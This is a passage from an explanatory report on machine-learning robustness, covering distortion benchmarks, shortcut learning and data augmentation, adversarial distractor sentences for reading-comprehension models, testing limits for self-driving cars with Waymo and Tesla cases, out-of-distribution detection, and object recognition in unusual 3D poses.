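The two EVA models, both large vision transformers, clearly beat the best person overall because they did better on the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. On the other three distortions, the best models and the best people were about level. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best multimodal models of 2026 would do.

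Li and colleagues also trained one large transformer on the six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from about 57 to 88 percent, with almost no loss on clean pictures. Geirhos and colleagues found the same pattern in 2018. The damaged pictures still contained plenty of usable information that the model hadn't learned to extract in its earlier training.

### Does broad data solve the problem?

There is a good case that training on enough kinds of damage largely solves the problem. Geirhos and colleagues showed that a single network can learn many distortions at once, and the web supplies examples of nearly every common kind. A classifier in a car needs to cope with fog, glare and motion blur, but probably not with mosaics. For that use, it may not matter whether the network learned a general principle or just saw enough foggy images. And when researchers invented kinds of damage not found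 on the web, the best models still beat the best of nineteen people, whereas in 2018 people had been well ahead.

Breadth of data may not be the only reason for the higher scores. The two EVA models are much larger than the ResNet-50, and most of their training used about 30 to 38 million images, far fewer than the two billion used for some lower-scoring models. However, the EVA models learned partly by imitating networks trained on web images. In another comparison, a mid-sized transformer trained on an enlarged ImageNet scored 47.1 percent, level with the average person, while one of similar size first trained on two billion web images scored 36.4 percent. The second transformer divides pictures into coarser patches, which may have lowered its score.

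Training methods can also prepare a model for damage that is supposed to be new to it. The EVA models learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures, which may have prepared them for stickers. Two BEiT-v2 models trained in a similar way also scored unusually high on stickers, at 43.8 and 34.6 percent, but under 12 percent on geometric shapes, worse than the ResNet-50. So training with hidden patches can't explain all of EVA's success, and its benefits don't reliably carry over from one kind of obstruction to another.

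High accuracy doesn't show that models recognise damaged objects as people do, either. Stickers hide between 66 and 92 percent of the object on average, depending on the level, and Li and colleagues think that models often use whatever remains of the background. They also measured how closely the models' failures matched people's on the same pictures, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models reached only about 0.4. A model that beats people on average can therefore still be brittle, because it can fail on many pictures that people get right.

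ImageNet-C and LAION-C both distort ordinary ImageNet photographs, in which objects mostly appear in familiar positions and settings, so a network can learn to recognise a bus through fog, noise or a layer of stickers without having to recognise one on its side.

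## Training examples that break misleading correlations

A network that recognises a bus through fog may still rely on the road around it. To remove this shortcut, researchers add examples that break the correlation, such as photographs of buses parked on grass. The method works when researchers know which feature the network relies on and can change it without changing anything else that matters. Otherwise, the network often learns another shortcut, sometimes from the added examples themselves.

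### How a network learns a shortcut and how to remove it

Suppose that in 950 of 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, the animal appears on its usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels. A network that uses only the background gets 95 percent right, and only its errors on the other 50 photographs push it to learn what the animals look like. Even if the animal's shape were a perfect guide, the network would probably still use the background, because training keeps rewarding higher confidence after every answer is right, and two cues give more confidence than one.

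To remove the shortcut, we take 900 of the 950 matching photographs, swap grass for sand and sand for grass, and add the edited copies with their labels unchanged. The background now matches the animal in 950 of 1,900 photographs, so it predicts the label no better than chance. If we added only 450 copies, the background would match in 950 of 1,450 photographs, or 66 percent, and would still help predict the label.

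Suppose the photographs also have a watermark that agrees with the label 90 percent of the time, because most of the cow pictures came from one agency. Swapping the background leaves the watermark in place, so it agrees with the label in 1,710 of the 1,900 photographs and moves from second-best shortcut to best.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) used a linear model to work out when this does harm. The model assumes that the cues are independent once the label is known. A cue that is right with probability *p* has a strength of *log(p / (1 − p))*. The classifier adds the strengths of the cues that point to the correct label and subtracts those of the misleading cues, and its answer is right if the total is above zero.

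The background in our example has a strength of about 2.9, and the watermark about 2.2. If the animal's shape indicates the correct label 88 percent of the time, its strength is about 2.0. The table gives the totals for photographs in which the shape indicates the correct label.

| Photograph | Total before adding edited copies | Total after |
|---|---|---|
| Background and watermark both agree | 7.1 | 4.2 |
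| Only the background misleads | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Only the watermark misleads | 2.7 | −0.2 |
| Both mislead | −3.1 | −0.2 |

The edited copies make the worst case less bad, but the network now fails on photographs with a misleading watermark, which it used to get right because the background outweighed the watermark. If the shape were right 99 percent of the time, its strength would be 4.6 and every total in the last column would be positive. We therefore don't have to remove every shortcut, as long as the genuine cue is stronger than all the remaining shortcuts combined.

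### Texture and shape

One of the best-known attempts to remove a shortcut from photographs targets texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time, compared with 22.1 percent for a standard ResNet-50.

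Texture is a very good cue on ImageNet. A network that could only combine evidence from patches 9 pixels wide had the correct label in its top five guesses for 70 percent of the photographs. To make texture useless, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which changes the texture but mostly keeps the shape. When they trained and tested the patch-based network on it, the figure fell to 10 percent.

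A ResNet-50 trained only on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81 percent of the time. It was also more accurate than the standard network on almost every kind of image damage tested, except blur. The table shows accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs after training on different mixtures of pictures.

| Training pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13% |
| Repainted | 60.18% |
| Both | 74.59% |
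| Both, then ordinary ones again | 76.72% |

The last row suggests that a network can stop using a shortcut without losing clean accuracy, but the change may not last. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that when a network trained on repainted pictures was trained further on ordinary ones, it went back to choosing texture 79.7 percent of the time. Texture helps a network classify ordinary photographs, so finishing its training on them can lead it to rely on texture again.

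### When one shortcut replaces another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset for studying two shortcuts at once. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object beside it. The network has to classify the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. In the training set, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) matches the car's type 95 percent of the time, and so does the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow).

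The table shows accuracy on pictures in the same mix as the training set, and how much accuracy changes when one or both cues are misleading. The "balanced" networks were trained on a subset of the training pictures in which the named cue did not predict the label.

| Training | Accuracy on the usual mix | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
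| Balanced for background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Balanced for object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Balanced for both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Balancing one cue removed the network's reliance on it but made the other cue three to four times as harmful. As in the cow example, accuracy still improved in the worst case, where both cues mislead. Balancing both cues solved the problem but greatly reduced overall accuracy, probably because few pictures were left. The rarest combination makes up 0.25 percent of the training set, so a fully balanced subset can keep only about 1 percent of the pictures.

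Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, uses edited pictures instead of discarding any. It trains a separate final layer on each kind of edit, and another layer that predicts which kind of change a test picture contains and weights the final layers' answers accordingly. The method did very well, but someone has to list the kinds of shortcut in advance.

General-purpose augmentation can also shift a network from one shortcut to another. CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, reduced the harm from a misleading object to 4.8 points but increased the harm from a misleading background to 45.0.

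Li and colleagues also found a previously unnoticed shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. When the researchers put a similar watermark on all the validation photographs, a standard ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 percent, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The average drop in overall accuracy across many kinds of models was 10.7 points. CLIP, a model that learned to match web pictures with their captions, dropped by only 4 to 5 points, but the watermark still raised its accuracy on cartons by at least 12 points. Carton pictures in the web collection LAION also have watermarks, which may explain CLIP's gain on cartons.

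Training on pictures with altered textures or backgrounds seemed to strengthen the watermark shortcut, as the watermark's benefit for cartons rose from 30 to 36 points. But this is weak evidence because ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per category, which makes a 6-point difference just three photographs. The UrbanCars results are much more convincing.

Alavi ran a test with nearly the same numbers as the cow example, using real photographs of birds pasted onto land and water scenes. The background matched the type of bird 95 percent of the time, and a watermark matched it 90 percent of the time. Randomising the background during training raised accuracy on the worst combination of cues from 66.5 to 93.4 percent, but lowered accuracy on pictures where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3 to 93.5 percent. Randomising the watermark as well raised accuracy on the worst combination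 to 98.2 percent.

The side effect was small here, perhaps because the network had already learned about birds from ImageNet, which made the bird itself a strong cue. It was much larger when Alavi trained networks from scratch to distinguish cats from dogs in tiny pictures with four artificial shortcuts. Removing a helpful shortcut while another was still misleading the network reduced accuracy by 32.7 points on average. These results agree well with the theory, but Alavi discloses using AI tools to help develop the theory, draft the proofs and design the experiments, so independent replication would be useful.

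### Distracting sentences

Programs that answer questions about a text can take a shortcut by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Jia and Liang exploited this in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) by adding a misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. One question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer is John Elway. After they added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the program answered "Jeff Dean".

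To make these sentences, a program replaced some words in the question with similar or opposite ones, invented an answer of the right type, and turned the result into a statement. People then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. The attack used whichever remaining sentence lowered a system's score the most. The average score of sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4 on F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how well the words in an answer match the correct ones. Human scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5, mostly because of unrelated mistakes.

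Jia and Liang then trained one system on the original paragraphs plus copies with distracting sentences added. They also modified the attack to use different invented answers and put the distracting sentence at the beginning of the paragraph.

| Test paragraphs | F1, ordinary training | F1, training with distracting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Distracting sentence at the end | 34.8 | 70.4 |
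| Modified attack | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The training almost solved the problem it targeted but hardly helped with a slightly different version. Jia and Liang concluded that the system had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual invented answers. The added examples contained their own shortcuts, which were easier to learn than the difference between a sentence that answers the question and one that only resembles the question.

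### Word order

Training on one kind of confounding example can also help a model with other kinds. In natural language inference, the task is to determine whether one sentence implies another. Models often predict that it does whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. That prediction is usually correct in MNLI, a standard training set, but "The lawyer saw the actor" does not imply "The actor saw the lawyer". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test called HANS from such cases in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019).

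In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) swapped the subject and object of sentences from MNLI and labelled the results as not implied by the originals. They added 1,215 such examples to about 297,000 ordinary ones and trained BERT, an early language model, on them all. On HANS cases where the two sentences share words but the first does not imply the second, accuracy rose from 28 to 73 percent. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84 percent.

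The swapped sentences also helped with grammatical constructions they did not contain. Accuracy rose from 33 to 83 percent on sentences with relative clauses, and from 41 to 89 percent on those with prepositional phrases such as "the judge behind the manager". Min and colleagues argue that BERT had already learned a good deal about sentence structure from its earlier training on text, and needed only a few examples to start using that knowledge for this task.

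This explanation also accounts for the failure on passive sentences. Accuracy on them reached only 13 percent, and it was 1 percent with passive sentences added to the training set. BERT may not have learned enough about passives for a small number of examples to help. The training also lowered accuracy on cases where the word-overlap rule gives the right answer.

Min and colleagues' examples had advantages over the distracting sentences because they came from a varied collection of real sentences, and no obvious detail, such as a fixed position, revealed the label. The model also had relevant knowledge it could use. Jia and Liang's system dated from 2017, before models such as BERT, so the better transfer may be partly due to the newer model.

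### Counterfactual examples

A counterfactual example changes the label and keeps the shortcut, the reverse of the edited cow photographs. A person makes the smallest edit that changes the correct label, such as replacing a cow with a camel on the same grass. The grass then appears equally often with both labels, and so does everything else in the picture that the person left alone. The method is attractive because it can therefore remove shortcuts that nobody has identified. Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues introduced it for text in 2020.

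*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains why this kind of data can fail. Suppose the first sentence is "Two children are eating a pizza" and the second, which it implies, is "The two children are eating something." An editor changes "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence, so the first no longer implies it. Because "two" appears in both versions, the pair suggests that numbers don't matter, but changing "two" to "three" would also have changed the answer. If editors never change a genuine cue, the method discourages the model from using it, just as it does with shortcuts.

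Joshi and He also analysed a linear model in which the genuine cues and the shortcuts are equally strong overall. If the edited cues account for less than about 77 percent of the genuine cues' combined strength (measured by its square), a model trained with the edited examples makes larger errors than one trained without them.

They then tested this on real data by training a language model on 1,400 examples at a time. The ordinary examples came from a standard dataset, and the others from pairs with a single type of edit. The table gives accuracy on various types of edit.

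| Training examples | Words replaced | Words inserted | Numbers or quantities changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |

Training on each type of edit improved the model on new examples of that type but made it worse on the other types shown here. Broader edits, which could replace any short phrase, transferred better. Some edits also transferred better in a second dataset of yes-or-no questions, where training on replaced words raised accuracy on changed numbers and quantities from 61.0 to 70.8 percent. Accuracy on a different inference dataset also rose when the same number of training examples covered more types of edit. The main weakness therefore seems to be that editors make too few kinds of change.

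Editors' habits can even strengthen a shortcut. If editors usually change a label from yes to no by inserting "not", that word predicts a no. Joshi and He found that the counterfactual data for language inference worsened known biases towards negation words and word overlap.

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, a 2020 paper by Huang and colleagues, compared counterfactual examples with the same number of new ordinary ones. The counterfactual examples improved generalisation no more than the ordinary ones did, and sometimes made models less robust to difficult test cases. Results are better for sentiment classification, where the model decides whether a review is positive. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that counterfactual reviews written by a language model improved accuracy on reviews from other sources, usually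 by more than human-edited reviews did. The machine-written reviews changed the text more than minimal edits do, which fits Joshi and He's argument for more varied edits.

### Examples written to fool a model

Another approach is to have people search for failures by writing questions while a model answers them and keeping the ones it gets wrong. This could expose shortcuts that no researcher has thought of, but the resulting questions may be unusual in other ways.

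*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) compares workers randomly assigned to write questions that fooled a model with workers assigned to write questions without one. Because the assignment was random, differences between the workers are unlikely to explain the results. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial questions but worse on a varied set of questions from other sources.

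One round of writing adversarial examples may not be enough. People tend to find the model's most obvious weaknesses first, and should have to look for others once it is retrained on those examples. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace and colleagues had people write language-inference examples over 20 rounds, with no model, with a fixed model, or with a model that kept improving. The final models trained on adversarial examples made about a quarter fewer errors on an expert-written test set than those trained on ordinary examples. But all the examples concerned a small set of passages, so we can't infer how many rounds a model would need to cover language in general.

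### Removing shortcuts from large language models

Most of these experiments used small models trained for a single task. Large language models also rely on shortcuts, and retraining them takes far more computation. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* says it is unclear how best to remove shortcuts from models trained first on huge general datasets and then on small specific ones.

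Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, use a second model to rewrite each input, rather than the training data, so that the shortcut takes different values. They then average the language model's answers across these versions. This method performed nearly as well as models trained on data in which the shortcut was balanced. However, the ideal weights for the average depend on the original training data, which users of a language model seldom have. The method also requires knowing which shortcut to change.

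Multiple shortcuts also remain a problem. *MiMu* (2025) proposes a way to reduce several at once in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The method is meant only to weaken these shortcuts, and the paper leaves open how shortcuts interact and which others the models may be using.

### Finding the shortcut and editing it cleanly

No method can reliably find shortcuts from the training data alone, because several rules can fit the same pictures, as they did with the stars and moons. Someone has to indicate which cue matters.

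Ordinary accuracy tests can also miss a shortcut while it is forming. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes a horse-and-zebra classifier trained with a growing share of watermarked pictures. When about 25 percent of the pictures had watermarks, the watermark changed accuracy by only 3.6 points, although it was already among the most influential parts of the picture. At higher shares the effect reached 50 points, and the classifier labeled every watermarked picture a zebra and every other picture a horse. Maps of influential regions can help find such shortcuts, but *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) warns that these maps can be unreliable and that models may use cues people can't see.

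Alavi tried to automate the search for shortcuts. One program describes the pictures that a classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, and those it confidently gets right. A language model uses the differences to propose shortcuts the classifier may be using, and the system then edits pictures to test whether each suspected cue changes the classifier's output. On the bird photographs, the system correctly identified both the background and the watermark as shortcuts.

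Making good edits was harder. Accuracy on the worst combination of cues reached 98.0 percent with exact edits, which were possible because the researcher had assembled the pictures from separate parts, but only 78.9 percent with edits by an image generator. The generator rarely damaged the main object, yet across the datasets only 14 to 43 percent of the edits that passed an automatic check had changed the background to the opposite type.

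Edits that change too much can also do harm. Alavi deliberately included some edited pictures that replaced the bird with one of the other type but kept the original label. When these made up 5 percent of the edited pictures and the network could still use the watermark as a shortcut, accuracy on the worst combination fell from 93.4 to 63.4 percent. The wrong labels made the bird a less reliable cue, and the network relied more on the watermark.

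A search that starts from a classifier's mistakes also needs pictures in which the shortcut fails. The bird dataset had plenty, because one background in twenty was misleading. If a shortcut works in every available picture, the classifier may make no mistakes that reveal it until an exception appears after deployment.

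## Rare events that no training set contains

Adversarial training, augmentation and edited examples all need someone to supply the altered inputs. Some events are so rare that even a huge dataset contains no example, and nobody thinks to make one. We can estimate how many such events a dataset will miss, but a model doesn't always fail on an event missing from its training data.

### How much a training set can cover

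If a rare event has probability *p* of appearing in any one example, the chance that it is absent from *n* independent examples is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. When *n* = 1/*p*, this is about 37 percent, so a scene that appears in one photograph in a million has about a 37 percent chance of being missing from a collection of a million photographs. We would need about three million photographs for a 95 percent chance of including it at least once.

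There are also many kinds of rare event. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10,000 kinds, each with a probability of one in a million. A training set of a million examples would miss about 3,700 of them. The missing kinds would make up only 0.37 percent of future inputs, so a network that failed on all of them could still have a clean accuracy above 99 percent. Doubling the training set would reduce the number missing to about 1,350. In practice, some events are far rarer than one in a million, and doubling the data hardly helps with those.

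Ordinary things can also combine in unusual ways. If we describe a street scene by ten factors, such as the weather, the time of day and the type of road, and each factor has five possible values, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. A training set the size of ImageNet's could include at most 13 percent of them.

However, a network may not need to see every combination. The same ten factors have only 1,125 pairs of values, and each scene contains 45 of those pairs, so a fairly small dataset can cover them all. If a network has learned to handle fog and to handle trucks, it may also handle a truck in fog. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) reports that the accuracy of some networks fell only gradually as inputs became less like the training data, sometimes at a rate comparable to people's.

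### How much testing can prove

Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a system's true failure rate is *F*, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without a failure is *(1 − F)ⁿ*, which falls to 5 percent when *F* is about 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For a thousand trials, that upper bound is 0.3 percent.

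*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, American road traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death before we could say with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher.

If deaths do occur, measuring the rate takes much longer. An estimate accurate to within 20 percent requires about 96 deaths, because the relative error is 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles.

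Kalra and Paddock assumed a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Fleets are larger now. The taxi company Waymo had 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a notice filed with the US vehicle safety regulator. The last column of the table applies their other assumptions to a fleet of that size.

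| Goal | Miles needed | Time with 100 cars | Time with 3,871 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the death rate is no higher than for human drivers, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years | 4 months |
| Measure the death rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 10 years |

A large fleet can thus collect useful evidence quickly, but only once it is on public roads. In a comment quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini agrees with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but points out that the calculation assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same. Waymo updated the software on its whole freeway fleet in June 2026. Strictly speaking, the count of miles restarts after each such change, though earlier miles remain some evidence if the change is small.

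### What simulation and adversarial search add

A simulator can make rare events common. Suppose a car fails only when the sun is low, a pale truck is crossing the road and the road is wet, and each condition independently holds in 1 percent of scenes. On real roads, this combination would occur about once in a million scenes. If testers include the low sun and the truck in every simulated scene, it occurs about once in a hundred scenes. They can then estimate the real failure rate by multiplying the simulated rate by 1/10,000, the real probability of the two conditions they fixed.

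Adversarial search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next scene. The program might move the sun or the truck a little, keep any change that brings the car closer to a crash, and repeat. In the school bus study, Anh Nguyen and colleagues searched over the poses of rendered objects in a similar way. Feng and colleagues (2023) trained simulated cars to make dangerous manoeuvres around the car under test. They report in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* that this sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

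These methods can only find failures that the simulator can represent. If it has settings for fog, sunlight and traffic but not for standing water, no search will show what the car does at a flooded road. The estimated failure rate also depends on the probability testers assign to each condition. In the example above, if wet roads and low sun tend to occur together, the true rate is higher than the calculated one. Kalra and Paddock call for new testing methods but expect some uncertainty to remain even with them.

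### A hospital model during COVID-19

Sometimes the whole population of inputs changes at once. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes one case. The University of Michigan Hospital used a model from the software company Epic to warn staff about patients who might have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because it was raising too many false alarms, which Finlayson and colleagues attribute to changes in the patient population during the pandemic.

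Wong and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts at 24 American hospitals around the time the first COVID-19 patients arrived. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9 to 21 percent. Total alerts rose by 43 percent, even though the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients. Some of the extra alerts may have been useful, since many COVID-19 patients were seriously ill, but they added to the staff's work at a very busy time.

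Epic's model was a fairly simple statistical formula, so this kind of failure isn't specific to neural networks. No hospital could have included COVID-19 patients in training data collected before the disease existed. Developers could have simulated a generic epidemic, but they would have had to guess its symptoms and which other patients would stay away from the hospital.

### Perception and planning failures on the road

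A self-driving system can fail in an unusual scene because it doesn't detect or recognise something important (a perception failure), or because it recognises the hazard but chooses the wrong action (a planning failure). Adding altered images to an image classifier's training data can help only with perception failures.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. In May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. When Waymo issued a recall in July, it told NHTSA that the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo updated the software to improve recognition, change the priorities and slow the car when it might be in a construction zone.

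A recall two months earlier involved a planning failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway. More pictures of floods would probably not have prevented this, because the car had detected the water.

NHTSA is investigating perception failures in Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies entirely on cameras. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the regulator reviewed, the system did not detect that glare, dust or similar conditions had impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or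 never detected it. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

The Tesla crashes are weaker evidence about rare events than they may seem. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common, so missing training examples are not an obvious explanation. The cameras may not have captured enough information. NHTSA has not yet reached a final conclusion on whether the system is defective.

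### Are these events hard for people too?

Road accidents give some support to Hendrycks's remark that people also struggle with rare events. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined two crashes from 2024 in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). In each, a Ford using a hands-free driving system hit a stationary car at night at more than 70 miles per hour. Neither the system nor the driver braked or steered.

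In San Antonio, the driver ahead of the Ford changed lanes in time to avoid the stationary car. In Philadelphia, the driver ahead swerved around the stopped cars but then lost control and hit the barriers. These scenes were difficult, but the NTSB found that both Ford drivers had adequate opportunity to see and avoid the hazard. It named driver distraction as a cause of both crashes, along with alcohol in Philadelphia. In San Antonio, it also listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary car as a contributing factor.

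Even if people and machines failed equally often, their failures could be distributed differently. Drivers vary, and Lohn notes that this diversity gives some protection against them all failing in the same way. Cars with the same software have less protection. The seven Waymo cars that entered closed lanes in the Bay Area all did so on the same day. But one software update can correct the mistake in every car, which is impossible with human drivers.

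### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and handing over

If a network can't handle every unusual input, it might at least detect when an input is unfamiliar and hand the decision to a person or a safer system. Some detectors measure how far an input is from the training data. Others look for low confidence in the network's answer or unusual patterns in its gradients.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared many detectors of unfamiliar pictures in *OpenOOD v1.5*. Their main score is the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar picture as more unusual than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50 percent. For a standard ImageNet network, a detector that used only the network's confidence scored about 85 percent on pictures very different from ImageNet's categories, and one of the stronger methods scored about 96 percent. On unfamiliar categories that resemble ImageNet's, the same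 two methods scored about 76 and 78 percent.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose it catches 95 percent of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 1 percent of familiar ones. If one input in 100,000 is unfamiliar, then out of a million inputs it will correctly flag about ten and wrongly flag about 10,000. A car that checked ten pictures a second would get a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Combining evidence over several pictures would help, but it would delay the warning.

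Tesla's experience gives a rough idea of how well detection works on the road. In June 2024, the company began updating its system for detecting a degraded view. NHTSA reports that, by Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time.

A correct warning is useful only if someone can act on it. The Ford in San Antonio was travelling about 33 metres every second. Its driver had been looking repeatedly at a screen, and the NTSB found that a brief glance at the road was enough to reset the distraction alert's timer. In the Tesla crashes, the circumstances suggest that drivers may not have known that the system could no longer handle the conditions or that they needed to intervene. NHTSA has asked Tesla how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it, the warning and the handover.

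Handing a doubtful case to a person is easier in medicine, where a doctor often has time to review the scan. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln slides cite work in which uncertainty estimates helped prevent overconfident diagnoses from skin cancer images. Lohn argues that detection is less valuable in a driverless car because there may be no one to take over. The car can still rely more on other sensors, such as radar, but these may fail in the same conditions.

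Another option is to keep the system away from conditions it can't handle. After the flood incident, Waymo used weather information and map changes to keep cars off higher-speed roads when and where flooding was likely. The car doesn't have to recognise that a scene is unfamiliar, but the company has to know about the hazard in advance.

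## Familiar objects in unusual poses

With a 3D model and a renderer, a program that turns the model into a picture, researchers can test a network on views that are rarely or never photographed, such as an overturned bus. In these tests, ordinary ImageNet networks recognised most objects from only a narrow range of views. Training on unusual views of a few objects helped very little with other objects. Larger training sets have narrowed the gap with people, and one family of multimodal models came close to human accuracy on a small test.

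### Searching for poses that fool a network

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, ran the experiment behind the school bus example. They bought about a hundred 3D models and kept the best 30, each from a different ImageNet category. Twenty were vehicles, and the rest were things that might appear in a street, such as a traffic light, an umbrella and a German shepherd. To check that the renderings were realistic enough, they tested Inception-v3, a convolutional network from Google, on ordinary views of the objects. It labelled 83.2 percent of these correctly, compared with 77.5 percent of ImageNet's own photographs.

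Six numbers describe an object's pose. Three give its position (left or right, up or down, and near or far), and three give its rotation. Yaw turns a bus as if it were rounding a corner, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tips it onto its side. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues drew all six numbers at random a million times under each of three lighting levels, rendered the object in each pose on a plain grey background, and gave the pictures to the network.

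The network correctly labelled the median object in only 3.09 percent of its poses. It did best on the umbrella, at 49.9 percent, and worst on the jeep, at 0.3 percent. The 97 percent failure rate is the median for all 30 objects, in poses that varied in position and distance as well as rotation, although the University of Nebraska–Lincoln slides describe it as the rate for rotated buses. The school bus was close to the median, with 3.5 percent correct.

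Other networks failed on the same poses. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 1,350 pictures that Inception-v3 had confidently mislabelled. AlexNet and ResNet-50 each got more than 99 percent of them wrong. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different collection of photographs, got 75.5 percent wrong on the 13 objects it could be tested on.

A second experiment measured how small a change could cause an error. It started from random poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly and changed one of the six numbers at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The table gives the medians.

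| What changed | Share of changes that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Up or down | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Near or far | 81% | 5.4% of the object's apparent area |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.3° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.2° |

A tilt of 8 degrees was enough to cause an error from a typical starting pose. But few of those poses were upright, and many may already have been close to causing an error. The experiment does not show that the network fails to recognise an upright bus when it tilts by 8 degrees.

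The failures also occur outside the simulator. Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had mislabelled and recreated the poses with their 3D models. The network also mislabelled 98.3 percent of the renderings based on photographs with unusual views. They found other confident errors by filming a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from strange angles.

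A lack of similar training examples is a likely cause of these failures. For a sample of the misclassified poses, Alcorn and colleagues searched the roughly 1,300 ImageNet training photographs of the same kind of object for the closest matches. Most of the matches looked quite different from the misclassified pose.

### How much of the failure comes from rotation

The 3 percent figure exaggerates the effect of rotation alone, because some poses hide what a viewer would need to see. Alcorn and colleagues did not test people on the same pictures, and they acknowledge that naming an object from an arbitrary pose is not always a well-defined task.

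Distance also made the test harder. In the ordinary views, the object was 4 to 8 units from the camera. The random poses spread it over a range 28 units deep, so it was usually farther away than in any ordinary view and looked smaller. Most of the network's correct answers were for objects near the camera. But small images did not always cause errors. When Alcorn and colleagues ran the same search on three soccer balls, which look much the same from every side, the network was wrong only 4 to 5 percent of the time.

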